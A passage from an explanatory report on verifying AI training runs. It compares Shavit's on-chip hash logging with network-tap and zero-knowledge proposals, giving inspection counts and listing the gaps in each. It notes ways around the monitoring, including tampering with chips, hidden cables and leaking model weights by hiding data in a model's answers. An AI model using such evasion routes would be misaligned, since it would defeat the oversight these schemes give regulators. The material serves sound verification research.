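Shavit's monitoring system is meant to catch large undeclared training runs. At random moments, a program built into each AI chip pauses the chip, saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips and read the hashes. For every hash, the owner must supply a training record that leads to matching weights and passes a proof-of-training-transcript check, so an undeclared run leaves hashes that the owner can't explain.

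Inspectors can work out how many chips to visit in much the same way as a verifier decides how many steps to rerun. Suppose $n$ of an owner's $C$ chips took part in a run, each chip saves a hash $r$ times a day on average, and $t$ days pass between rounds of inspection. A randomly chosen chip then carries evidence with probability

$$\frac{n}{C}\left(1-e^{-rt}\right)$$

With 4,030 of 100,000 chips in the run, a hash every ten days and monthly inspections, this comes to 3.8%. About 60 inspections, spread over a year-long run, would find evidence 90% of the time. Smaller runs take far more inspections:

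| Arithmetic operations in the run | NVIDIA H100 chips needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year, out of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 314 | 771 |
| $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 4,030 | 60 |

If the rules forbid runs above a certain size, the guarantee covers only runs at least twice that size, because a hash from before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of around $10^{25}$ operations. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

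Chipmakers would have to give each chip a permanent identity, write the logging program, and stop owners from replacing it with another program or an older version. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can defeat these protections, but usually has to damage the chip to do it, so inspectors need to examine chips physically. Inspectors also need a register of who owns every chip. Shavit thinks this is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, and governments could track chips from there.

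The system has large gaps. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Nobody has a simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee therefore covers only chips whose owners agree to monitoring.

### Capturing evidence from the network

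Two proposals from June 2026 collect evidence from a data centre's cables and need no logging program on the AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put devices called taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that enters or leaves. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work explains that data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is.

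Rival governments would have trouble agreeing on a chip that both trusted to do the hashing. The design avoids this problem by using glass splitters, which copy the light in a cable without any processor. Each side can use its own equipment to monitor the other's. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the system needs, so neither controls the result.

The taps are meant to make it hard to get the results of undeclared training out of the data centre, but they don't prevent the training itself. Someone has to guard the building against hidden cables and radio links, and an operator could still hide information in the wording of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They have not yet tested the complete system, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about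 as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' zero-knowledge design would tap the links between machines. The trainer could also commit in advance to a maximum amount of computation, and every later proof would include a running total. This would limit the declared run but would not cover computation on other machines.

| Proposal | Needed from hardware makers | Needed from inspectors | What it misses |
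|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips with permanent identities and protected logging programs | A register of owners and physical checks of sampled chips | Unregistered chips and small runs |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Ordinary network parts, with no change to AI chips | Taps on every outside link, a guarded building and a secure place to rerun work | Work whose results stay inside |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Taps fast enough for training traffic, or network cards that sign their reports | Installing the taps and challenging steps | Traffic inside each machine |

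None of these systems would detect the 6,000-step model, which a home computer could train. Shavit leaves personal computers out on purpose, because monitoring them would mean watching what individuals do with their own machines.
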